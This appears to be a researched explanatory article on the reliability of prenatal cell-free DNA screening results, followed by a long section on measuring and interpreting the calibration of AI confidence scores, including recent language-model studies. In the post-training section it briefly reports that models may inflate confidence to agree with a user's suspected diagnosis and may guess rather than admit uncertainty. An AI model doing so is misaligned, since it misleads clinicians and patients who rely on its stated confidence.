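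Cost does not explain every refusal. In Guangxi, insurance covered the confirmatory test, and staff counselled every woman with a positive result and recommended the test. About one in ten women with a trisomy result still declined. At the Hebei hospital that Du and colleagues studied, only 15 of 1,364 women declined after counselling. But those women had already come to the hospital to discuss their results, so they may have been unusually willing to have more tests.

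### What people understood a positive result to mean

The best-known case comes from a 2014 inquiry by the New England Center for Investigative Reporting, which WGBH published. In spring 2013 Stacie Chapman was nearly three months pregnant when her doctor phoned to say her fetus had tested positive for Edwards syndrome (trisomy 18). The doctor explained that the test had a 99% detection rate and offered further testing. Chapman wanted to end the pregnancy immediately, and by that afternoon a nurse had found a doctor who could do it the next morning. Then Chapman's own doctor called back and urged her to wait. A diagnostic test showed that the fetus did not have Edwards syndrome, and her son was a healthy one-year-old when the article appeared.

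The 99% was the test's sensitivity, not its PPV. A study by the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics found that among older pregnant women such as Chapman, about 64% of positive results for Edwards syndrome were correct. Her son therefore had about a 36% chance of being unaffected, not the 1% that the figure she heard seemed to imply. A health professional involved in the case said the doctor also did not know at first how often the screen was wrong. Offering a confirmatory test was not enough, probably because a patient who believes a result is 99% certain sees little reason to confirm it.

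A woman at Stanford University ended her pregnancy after a positive screening result, even though a confirmatory test had shown that the fetus was fine. Athena Cherry, the pathology professor whose laboratory examined the fetal cells, said of the screening result, "She felt it couldn't be wrong." The patient apparently trusted the screen's advertised accuracy more than the confirmatory test.

Professional counselling doesn't always correct the mistake. WGBH (2016) reported on Jessica Daviso, a Massachusetts patient whose counsellor worked for the testing laboratory. Daviso said the counsellor never told her that her result was "probably wrong". American law required most medical companies to disclose what they paid doctors, but not what they paid genetic counsellors, so patients could not easily check for a conflict of interest. Julia's nurse had not heard of trisomy 16, so she borrowed Julia's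 phone, searched for the condition and read the results aloud. Julia learned how severe the condition was, but nobody told her that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists did not recommend screening for it, partly because the screening's false-positive rate was unknown.

The companies replied that they recommend confirmatory tests and that doctors are responsible for explaining the limits of screening. An executive at Sequenom, which made Chapman's test, said it could be "extremely challenging" to get patients to understand those limits. Julia's husband thought the companies "like to have it both ways", because they advertise 99% accuracy but answer complaints about false positives by saying the test is not diagnostic.

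These accounts show how the misunderstanding happens but not how often, because journalists were looking for errors and people with bad experiences had more reason to respond. ProPublica heard from more than a thousand people in six countries, and many said the tests had given them peace of mind or an early warning.

Warton and Vears (2025), in *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on and experiences with non-invasive prenatal testing*, reviewed 65 studies of clinicians, with 9,971 participants in total, and note existing doubts about whether training has kept up with the test's rapid spread. A survey at a hospital in Ganzhou, China, found that more than 80% of respondents wanted to know about possible microdeletions and small duplications, even if the PPV was not high. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *The performance evaluation of NIPT for fetal chromosome microdeletion/microduplication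 detection*, give this as their reason for reporting such results. People can reasonably want uncertain information, but this doesn't show that they will judge its uncertainty correctly when they get a positive result.

### What women without confirmation decided

Several hospitals have followed women who had a positive result and no confirmatory test during the pregnancy. The study from a hospital in Wuhan, *Application of non-invasive prenatal testing for fetal chromosomal disorders in low-risk pregnancies* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), covered women under 35 with no known risk factors. The table shows how many of the women without confirmation ended the pregnancy. "Other results" include unusual numbers of sex chromosomes, rare trisomies, and missing or duplicated pieces of chromosomes.

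| Hospital | Trisomy 21, 18 or 13 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangxi (Zou and colleagues) | 4 of 4 | 6 of 27 |
| Guangxi (Chen, Lai and colleagues) | 35 of 54 | 7 of 48 |
| Xiamen (Ge and colleagues) | 17 of 46 | 4 of 99 |
| Shaoxing (Sun and colleagues) | 19 of 30 | not studied |
| Wuhan (Huang and colleagues) | 3 of 4 | 5 of 22 |
| Ganzhou (Shen and colleagues) | not studied | 7 of 120 |
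| New Jersey (*Outcomes of pregnancies that screened positive for sex chromosome aneuploidy*) | not studied | 0 of 37 |

In total, 57% of women with an unconfirmed trisomy result ended the pregnancy (78 of 138), compared with 8% of women with another result (29 of 353). These totals are rough because some of the other women miscarried and some hospitals lost contact with patients. In Xiamen, for example, 45 of the 107 women with an unconfirmed trisomy or sex-chromosome result have no reported outcome.

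The 78 women are 57% of the minority who skipped confirmation, but about 6% of everyone with a positive trisomy result at those five hospitals. An American study by Natera, which WGBH cited in 2014, found a similar proportion for chromosomal conditions generally. Of 356 women with a high-risk result, 22 (6%) ended the pregnancy without an invasive test.

Women may have been less willing to act on the other results because many of those conditions are milder, or because they knew the results were less reliable. Chen, Lai and colleagues argue that the decisions in Guangxi were consistent with each result's PPV, but the fit is loose. Women ended similar shares of unconfirmed pregnancies after positive results for trisomy 18 (72%) and trisomy 21 (70%), although the PPV was 54% for trisomy 18 and 88% for trisomy 21. Trisomy 18 is usually fatal, so severity probably mattered as well as the chance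 that the fetus had the condition.

The New Jersey hospital looked only at sex-chromosome results, and every patient saw a genetic counsellor before and after screening. Nobody there is known to have ended a pregnancy based on an unconfirmed result. Of the 37 women without prenatal confirmation, seven miscarried, two learned that the extra X chromosome was their own, and the hospital lost contact with eight. Seventeen had their babies tested after birth, and ten of those babies had typical chromosomes.

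In Ganzhou, 113 of the 120 women gave birth to apparently healthy babies. Some of their positive results may still have been correct, because 57% of results were confirmed among the women there who had a confirmatory test, and a microdeletion may have no visible effect on a newborn.

Women usually continued the pregnancy after a negative confirmatory test. In Shaoxing, 90 women with a positive trisomy result learned that it was false. One of them miscarried and the other 89 had healthy babies.

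### Decisions that also relied on ultrasound

Some of the women who skipped confirmation had evidence beyond the blood test. If a fetus screens positive for trisomy 13 and a scan shows a malformation typical of the condition, the probability of trisomy 13 is much higher than the blood test's PPV.

Ge and colleagues give the most detail. They list 20 women in Xiamen who ended a pregnancy after an unconfirmed trisomy or sex-chromosome result:

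- In ten cases the scan showed structural abnormalities, such as heart defects or a cleft lip.
- In eight there is no scan information.
- In the other two, there was a scan but no major malformation. One fetus had a short thigh bone and the umbilical cord around its neck. The other had a positive result for trisomy 13, and the only recorded scan finding was a normal measurement of the fluid at the back of its neck.

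The mother in that last case was 43, which made a trisomy more likely. Even so, when doctors at the hospital checked positive results for trisomy 13, only 9 of 31 were correct.

Smaller groups of cases show the same mixture of evidence. *Expanded non-invasive prenatal testing offers better detection of fetal copy number variations* lists 15 pregnancies, including two that were terminated after scans had shown severe abnormalities. Genetic testing confirmed trisomy 18 in both. *Multisite assessment of the impact of cell-free DNA-based screening* covers 24 pregnancies with a positive result for a rare trisomy and no test to confirm it in the fetus. Two women ended the pregnancy, one after an abnormal scan and the other after prenatal diagnosis of a single-gene mutation. Half of the 24 fetuses died in the womb without a termination.

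Other studies do not separate the reasons for termination. Shen and colleagues report that the seven terminations in Ganzhou were for "ultrasound anomalies or for other reasons". The Jiangxi outcome table groups women only by chromosomal result, so we cannot tell from its 4 of 4 whether anyone relied on the blood test alone. In Wuhan, women had normal scans before they entered the study, but later scans may have found anomalies. Doctors there tested tissue after two of the terminations and confirmed the trisomy in both fetuses.

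### How many of these pregnancies were unaffected?

Nobody knows how often women have ended healthy pregnancies after a high-risk result. The 2014 inquiry found at least three such cases at Stanford, including the woman who disbelieved her confirmatory test. These cases were discovered because a laboratory examined the fetal cells. No one examines the cells after most terminations without confirmation, and in 2022 American testing companies did not have to report wrong results publicly.

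Of the 35 women in the Guangxi figures who ended a pregnancy on an unconfirmed trisomy result, 19 had a result for trisomy 21, 13 for trisomy 18 and 3 for trisomy 13. Among women who had the confirmatory test, 12% of trisomy 21 results, 46% of trisomy 18 results and 80% of trisomy 13 results were false. If the same proportions applied to the 35, about 11 of the fetuses did not have the trisomy.

The real number is probably lower, because women who had seen a malformation on a scan had less reason to seek confirmation and their results were more likely to be correct. But the study does not report how many of the 35 had such a scan, so the calculation shows only that the number could be substantial. The calculation also doesn't apply to the United States, where the costs, laws and attitudes to disability are different.

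### False reassurance

The opposite mistake is to treat a negative result as a guarantee. Amanda, another patient in ProPublica's investigation, received a report giving a "greater than 99%" likelihood that her baby did not have trisomy 13. Her daughter had the condition and died 28 hours after birth. That figure was probably accurate for the group of women who received it, but trisomy 13 is so rare that the figure would also have been accurate before the test. Amanda said that with a diagnosis, she and her husband would have spared their daughter futile treatment and arranged a baptism. WGBH interviewed Belinda Boydston, whose result gave a 0.01% chance of Edwards syndrome. Her son had the condition and lived for four days.

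Low-risk results are rarely wrong about the common trisomies. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Cell-Free DNA Screening for Fetal Common Aneuploidies*, followed 82,511 pregnancies in Guangxi with low-risk results and found four missed cases of trisomy 21 or 18, about 1 in 20,000. They also found 20 other chromosomal abnormalities that the screen had missed. Only about 1% of these women or their babies had further genetic testing, so the screen may have missed more abnormalities, especially those that are hard to see at birth.

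A normal result can come from a sample with no fetal DNA in it. Two Boston obstetricians, with funding from a testing company, sent five companies blood from two women who were not pregnant. Three of the companies reported a healthy female fetus. A woman's own DNA normally produces the same result, so a laboratory that doesn't check whether the sample contains enough placental DNA can mistake her DNA for the fetus's.

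Mary Norton, senior author of the SMART study of 22q11.2 screening, worries that negative results can be "falsely reassuring", especially for younger patients. Their babies are more likely to have non-genetic problems, which other screening methods can detect but NIPT cannot.

Doctors can also fail to follow up a positive result. Martin, Norton and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of high-risk prenatal screening results for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, re-examined the 38 high-risk pregnancies in SMART. Twenty-one of the women had prenatal diagnostic testing. It confirmed the deletion in three pregnancies, and all three women ended the pregnancy. No woman in the high-risk group ended a pregnancy without confirmation.

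Thirteen babies in the follow-up were still at high risk at birth because nobody had confirmed or ruled out the deletion. Seven of them left hospital without a genetic test. Nine had no heart ultrasound, and seven had no calcium measurement, although low calcium is a treatable effect of the deletion. Some may have had these tests later, but the researchers collected no data after discharge. Of the nine babies in SMART born with the deletion, six went home without a diagnosis. Three of the six had a low-risk screening result, and three had a high-risk one.

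## When does an AI's confidence score equal its chance of being right?

A confidence score equals the chance of being right when the system is calibrated for cases like the one at hand. Researchers can't check calibration on a single case. If a system gives a patient an 80% risk and she turns out to be healthy, the score may still have been right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Researchers need many cases with known outcomes, and the result depends on which cases they group together.

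### Measuring calibration

Researchers often start with a *reliability diagram*. They sort predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 70% to 80%. For each bin, they plot the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions that came true on the vertical axis. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points below the line indicate overconfidence.

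The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies:

ECE = Σ w × |p − o|

For each bin, w is the bin's share of all cases, p is the average stated probability and o is the observed share that turned out true. The ECE depends on how many bins the researchers choose, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 language models. Suppose a system scores half its cases at 81% and half at 89%, and is right in 91% of the first half and 79% of the second. If a single bin covers 80% to 90%, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

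The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a system gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, so exaggeration doesn't pay. If all the cases in each group have the same stated probability, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

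Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ w × (p − o)². Despite its name, a high value is bad, because it measures miscalibration.
- Resolution = Σ w × (o − r)², where r is the base rate. It measures how well the scores separate patients into groups with different outcomes.
- Uncertainty = r × (1 − r). It depends only on the base rate, so no system can change it.

A small example has 100 patients, of whom 30 have a disease:

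| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Reliability is 0.016, resolution is 0.060 and uncertainty is 0.210, which gives a Brier score of 0.166. Changing the label "80%" to "60%" would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.150. The ECE would also be zero if all 100 patients got a risk of 30%, but the Brier score would rise to 0.210.

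Two systems can therefore have similar Brier scores but very different ECEs. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109), but Claude's ECE was 0.25 and Gemini's was 0.08. Claude's confidence scores were further from its actual accuracy, but better accuracy or separation offset this in the Brier score. A hospital could correct much of the error in Claude's scores by relabelling them if it had enough cases with known diagnoses.

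Errors in rare positive results barely change either measure. Suppose a laboratory had printed "99% likely" on all 38 high-risk results in SMART, the study of screening for the 22q11.2 deletion, and the correct probability on all the low-risk ones. Only 24% of the high-risk results were true positives, so each figure would have been 75 percentage points too high. But those 38 patients were among 18,014, so the ECE would be less than 0.002, which looks almost perfect. For a rare condition, a calibration figure is informative only if researchers calculate it separately for the positive results.

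### Temperature scaling

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the accurate networks of the time were often more overconfident than older, simpler ones. They showed that a correction with a single adjustable number, called *temperature scaling*, often worked well:

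probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. Developers choose the temperature T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases with known answers. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one makes the probabilities less extreme. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a score of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (7 to 1).

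This adjustment cannot add information. When there are two possible answers, it keeps the cases in the same order, so the system separates true cases from false ones exactly as well as before. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an imaginary participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every wrong one. That participant is badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could identify every error. It is worse when confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when its reading was correct and 92.7% when it was wrong. Adjusting those scores could lower them, but it could hardly help a doctor tell which readings to doubt.

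Temperature scaling also applies the same correction to every case, so it can't fix a system that is overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about another. It always leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct for a move to a place where the condition is much rarer and every score should be lower.

### The Hebei study and calibration within groups

The score from a prenatal blood test shows how much the meaning of one number can depend on the group. The Z-score measures how unusual the DNA count is, and it isn't a probability. A laboratory could turn it into one by checking how often earlier positives with similar scores were correct. Du and colleagues, in their October 2026 study of 1,326 positive results at a hospital in Hebei, report the figures for such a check. These are some of the score bands:

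| Z-score | PPV for trisomy 21 | PPV for trisomy 18 | PPV for trisomy 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 5 to 6 | 50% | 56% | 11% |
| 6 to 7 | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| 9 to 10 | 86% | 71% | 0% |
| 15 or more | 95% | 71% | 50% |

Results with a score between 6 and 7 were usually correct for trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) but, in this sample, never correct for trisomy 13. A doctor who learned from Down syndrome cases that a score of 6 is fairly convincing would be badly wrong about trisomy 13.

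The exact percentages are much less certain than they look in the table. The study doesn't give the number of women in each band, but it had only 374 positives for trisomy 21, 110 for trisomy 18 and 76 for trisomy 13, spread over 13 bands. The smallest group that could produce the 85% figure is 27 women, 23 of them with correct results, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 96%. For trisomy 13, the average band held about six women. If the true PPV were 11%, the overall figure for trisomy 13, all six results would be false about half the time. The 0% for a score of 6 is therefore weak evidence that this score is worse than others for trisomy 13, but the overall PPV is clearly low.

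The sample also includes only women who had a positive result, came to this hospital and had an invasive test, so the figures may not apply to women elsewhere. Several laboratories did the blood tests, and before a free screening programme began in 2019, they used three kinds of sequencing machine. A score of 6 may not have meant the same on each.

A confidence score can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still be wrong for the conditions within it. Of the 560 positives for the three trisomies, 364 (65%) were correct. If every report had given a 65% chance, the reports would have been perfectly calibrated for these women as a group. But the share of positives that were correct was 79% for trisomy 21, 56% for trisomy 18 and 11% for trisomy 13. The sex-chromosome results have the same problem. Their overall PPV was 47%, but it was 73% when the test indicated an extra chromosome and 21%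 when it indicated a missing one.

Splitting the groups further changes the figures. For trisomy 21, the PPV was 72% in women under 35 and 88% in older women. For trisomy 18, it was 15% if the ultrasound scan was normal and 55% if it showed one "soft marker", a minor feature that is more common in affected fetuses. If a doctor told a woman with a positive result for trisomy 18 and a normal scan that the result had a 56% chance of being right, that figure would be correct for the whole group but much too high for women like her.

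*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter standard, also called multicalibration, that addresses this problem. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. For example, among women under 35 with a score of 80%, about 80% should be carrying a fetus with the condition, and the same should hold among women with a normal scan and among women with a positive result for trisomy 18. One way to achieve this is to find a group and a score level where the average score doesn't match the actual rate, correct those scores, and repeat until no large error remains. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used, so the process eventually stops.

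Multicalibration needs a lot of data. Dividing the Hebei trisomy results by three conditions, 13 score bands, two age groups and five kinds of scan finding would create 390 cells for 560 women. Most cells would hold one woman or none. Developers therefore have to choose groups that are large enough to check, and multicalibration doesn't protect any group they leave out.

Language models' calibration also varies between groups of questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Question difficulty and ambiguous answer keys may explain part of the gap, and 100 questions per specialty give only a rough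 estimate. Still, a hospital that saw only the overall ECE would not know that the error was about three times as large in one specialty as in another.

### Correcting for a new base rate

The base rate is one difference between groups that a simple formula can correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a condition after seeing a patient's data are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of those data. If a score is calibrated in the old setting, its odds already contain the old base-rate odds. Dividing these out leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new base-rate odds gives the answer for the new setting:

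new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose developers trained a system on data in which half the cases were positive, and its scores are calibrated for that data. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of cases are positive in a new setting, the base-rate odds become 1 to 99. The corrected odds are then 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

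| Calibrated score at a 50% base rate | At a 10% base rate | At a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 98% | 84% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Corrections of this size can be necessary because developers often train on balanced collections so that there are enough rare cases to learn from. The formula can also be used in reverse to compare base rates between groups. In Hebei, the odds that a positive result for trisomy 21 was correct were about 2.5 to 1 in younger women and 7.4 to 1 in older women. If the test performed identically in both groups, the base-rate odds were about three times as high among the older women.

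The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. Affected and unaffected cases must each produce the same range of data in the new setting as in the old one. This assumption fails if a clinic sees milder disease than the hospital where developers built the system, or if a laboratory changes its equipment. The correction also requires knowing the new base rate, which can be hard to find out.

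A confidence score written as a percentage may not be the chance of being right. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) starts with the example of a teacher who pastes a student's essay into an AI detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". Most readers would take this as the probability that an AI wrote the essay. It could also be the share of sentences that look machine-written, the essay's rank within some reference collection, or a raw score that developers rescaled to look like a percentage.

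Schnell then considers an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays come from AI, 95% of the flags are correct, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only 1% of essays come from AI, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99, giving about 0.19 to 1, so only 16% of the flags are correct.

In a 2023 experiment, Weixin Liang and colleagues, whose work Schnell describes, gave seven detectors 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 12%.

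The base-rate formula gives a badly wrong answer for non-native writers if it assumes a 5% false-positive rate. If a detector catches 95% of AI essays, the formula says a flag raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 1% to 16%. With a false-positive rate of 61%, the flag would raise it to only about 1.5%. The detectors with the 61% rate are now old, and Schnell also cites a study in which detectors built for one standardized exam separated human from AI essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. A detector therefore needs a new test in each new setting.

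If some texts could come from either a person or an AI, even the best detector will sometimes be wrong. Schnell shows that when both sources are equally common, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between the two distributions of texts, so an overlap of 10% means an error rate of at least 5%. A 100% probability of AI authorship would be correct only for a text that no human could have produced. Reducing the error below this minimum requires new evidence, such as a student's answers to questions about the essay. In prenatal screening, amniocentesis provides new evidence.

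### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model has no single confidence score, unlike a blood test, which has a fixed scoring procedure. Researchers use three main methods to get a score from a model, and the results can differ widely.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. This is less useful for ordinary writing, because many different sentences can express the same diagnosis and each has its own probability. Companies also often withhold token probabilities.

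A *stated percentage* is easier to get. The researcher asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer, and the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output.

*Agreement across repeated answers* requires asking the model the same question many times. If 16 of 20 answers name the same disease, the agreement is 80%. This method works without access to the model's internals, but it takes more compute than asking once and cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

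*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence percentages that models stated with the agreement among their repeated answers. Each model answered each of 94 teaching cases from a Korean ultrasound society 20 times. The table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The last column combines agreement with stated confidence.

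| Model | First answer correct | Stated percentage | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini was the most accurate model, but its first stated percentage was almost useless for identifying its errors. Agreement among its repeated answers worked much better. For Claude, a single stated percentage worked about as well as agreement among 20 repeated answers. With only 94 cases, each figure could be off by about 0.1, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

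The results for GPT-4o show why agreement among answers can mislead. Its answers were almost as consistent as Gemini's, but it was right in fewer than half the cases and often repeated the same mistake.

A model's accuracy also affects how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model with little information about a question has little to base its confidence on. Servajean and Servajean adjust for this with a measure from psychology that compares the separation a model achieves with the best separation its task performance allows. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium all fell short of that limit on three language tasks, although some results came close.

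### How post-training changes calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then use *post-training* to make this base model follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training often makes calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

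*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes this to the different goals of the two kinds of training. Suppose that for one kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time. Training that matches the frequencies in the data gives A a probability of about 70%. *Reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, pushes A's probability towards 100%, because answering A every time earns the most. But A is still right only 70% of the time.

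Grading adds to the problem because most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. Post-training can also make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user, so if a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may report higher confidence in it.

This damage affects token probabilities most directly. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking a post-trained model for a percentage can give better calibration than reading its token probabilities, but the result depends on how the request is worded. Developers can also train a model on its confidence, for instance by penalizing the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

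Such training helps, but calibration remains worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method called CalibSFT. When the researchers combined several answers to each question, the method reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on data like those in training and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other data. After training, the model was therefore about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before training.

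More reasoning doesn't reliably improve confidence scores either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) collected scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved each problem. The later scores were often better, but on logic problems Claude's expected calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Writing out a long argument apparently raised its confidence in wrong answers too.

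### Measurements on recent models

The best models can be well calibrated on ordinary test questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better) on 200 multiple-choice questions, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. A model that guessed among the four options and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.367.

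Results on medical exam questions are similar. In the study by Boie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both had an average ECE of about 0.06. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude but more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-calibrated model can become poorly calibrated when the questions change. On 500 medical questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and gave an average confidence of 81%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option, now the correct one, only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.60.

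The test is somewhat unfair, because the questions kept all the clinical information and lacked only the right answer. A person might also choose the nearest remaining option. But real patients can have a disease that isn't on the list, and an average confidence of 69% would then be far too high. GPT-4o chose the new option more often, 38% of the time, but it was also wrong with high confidence far more often (43% of all questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5).

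GPT-4o's stated confidence and token probabilities were both close to 87%, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right 24% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 99.8% and its token probabilities averaged 66%.

The same researchers also added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to the original questions. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers count as a failure. This seems too harsh for GPT-5. The warnings removed nothing from the questions and GPT-5's accuracy stayed the same, so lowering its confidence would have made it less well calibrated.

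Calibration tends to be worse on tasks that are closer to clinical work than exams are. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in a diagnosis from one to five. Every model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2 and hardly changed with how difficult dermatologists found the case. When Gemini 3 Flash gave the top rating, its diagnosis matched the reference 67% of the time. A clinic that sent only the low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many of the difficult ones.

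The most accurate model doesn't always give the best probabilities. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared models that had to choose among several actions for a patient. GPT Sol was the most accurate, but Jev had the best Brier score (lower is better), at 0.610 to Sol's 0.632. Jev's lead depended on the scoring method. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.793, worse than the 0.750 it would have got by giving every action the same probability. GPT Sol recognized 10 of the 37 points where the right action was to ask for clarification.

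The same percentage can also mean different things from different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a simple quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its confidence averaged 89%. GPT's confidence nearly matched its accuracy only on these easy questions. When it had to find answers in a folder of financial documents, its accuracy fell to 83%, or 79% with irrelevant files added. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, reports that models in this harder test gave the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

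### Average accuracy and consistency

When a model gives no confidence score, a user may treat its average accuracy as the chance that an answer is right, but that average doesn't show how consistent the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

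Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A clinic that uses a model thousands of times will therefore see many errors even if each answer is very likely to be correct.

However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who took 97% as the chance of a correct answer would be too confident about images and not confident enough about text. The 65% average in Hebei was similarly too high for trisomy 13 and too low for trisomy 21.

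The researchers chose questions that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. The exam also doesn't measure stated confidence. But when the five best models had four tries, they got at least one correct answer in every family, which suggests that many of their mistakes were inconsistent. A user who sees only one answer has no sign of such a mistake, but asking again would often expose it.

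## How do people read an AI's stated confidence?

A well-calibrated score can still mislead people who misread it, and experiments have found at least four ways this happens. People ignore how rare a condition is, mistake a system's average accuracy for the chance that one particular output is right, and trust an answer because it is fluent or long. Their confidence in their own judgement also shifts with how confident the AI appears. Most of these experiments used online volunteers and quiz questions or imaginary patients, so a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants.

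### Ignoring the base rate

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave a short problem to 20 medical students, 20 interns and 20 senior physicians at four Harvard teaching hospitals. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test catches every case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the participants got it right.

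People who are learning to build AI make the same mistake. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, questioned 98 people taking introductory machine learning courses, including computing undergraduates, computer science teachers and social scientists. Their problem described an algorithm that detects every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of other photos, in a collection where 1 photo in 1,000 shows a lion. The chance that a flagged photo shows a lion is again about 2%. Of the participants, 61% answered wrongly, and the most common wrong answer was 95%, which 32% of them chose. They did better than the Harvard group, but they had a list of answers to choose from, so some may have guessed correctly.

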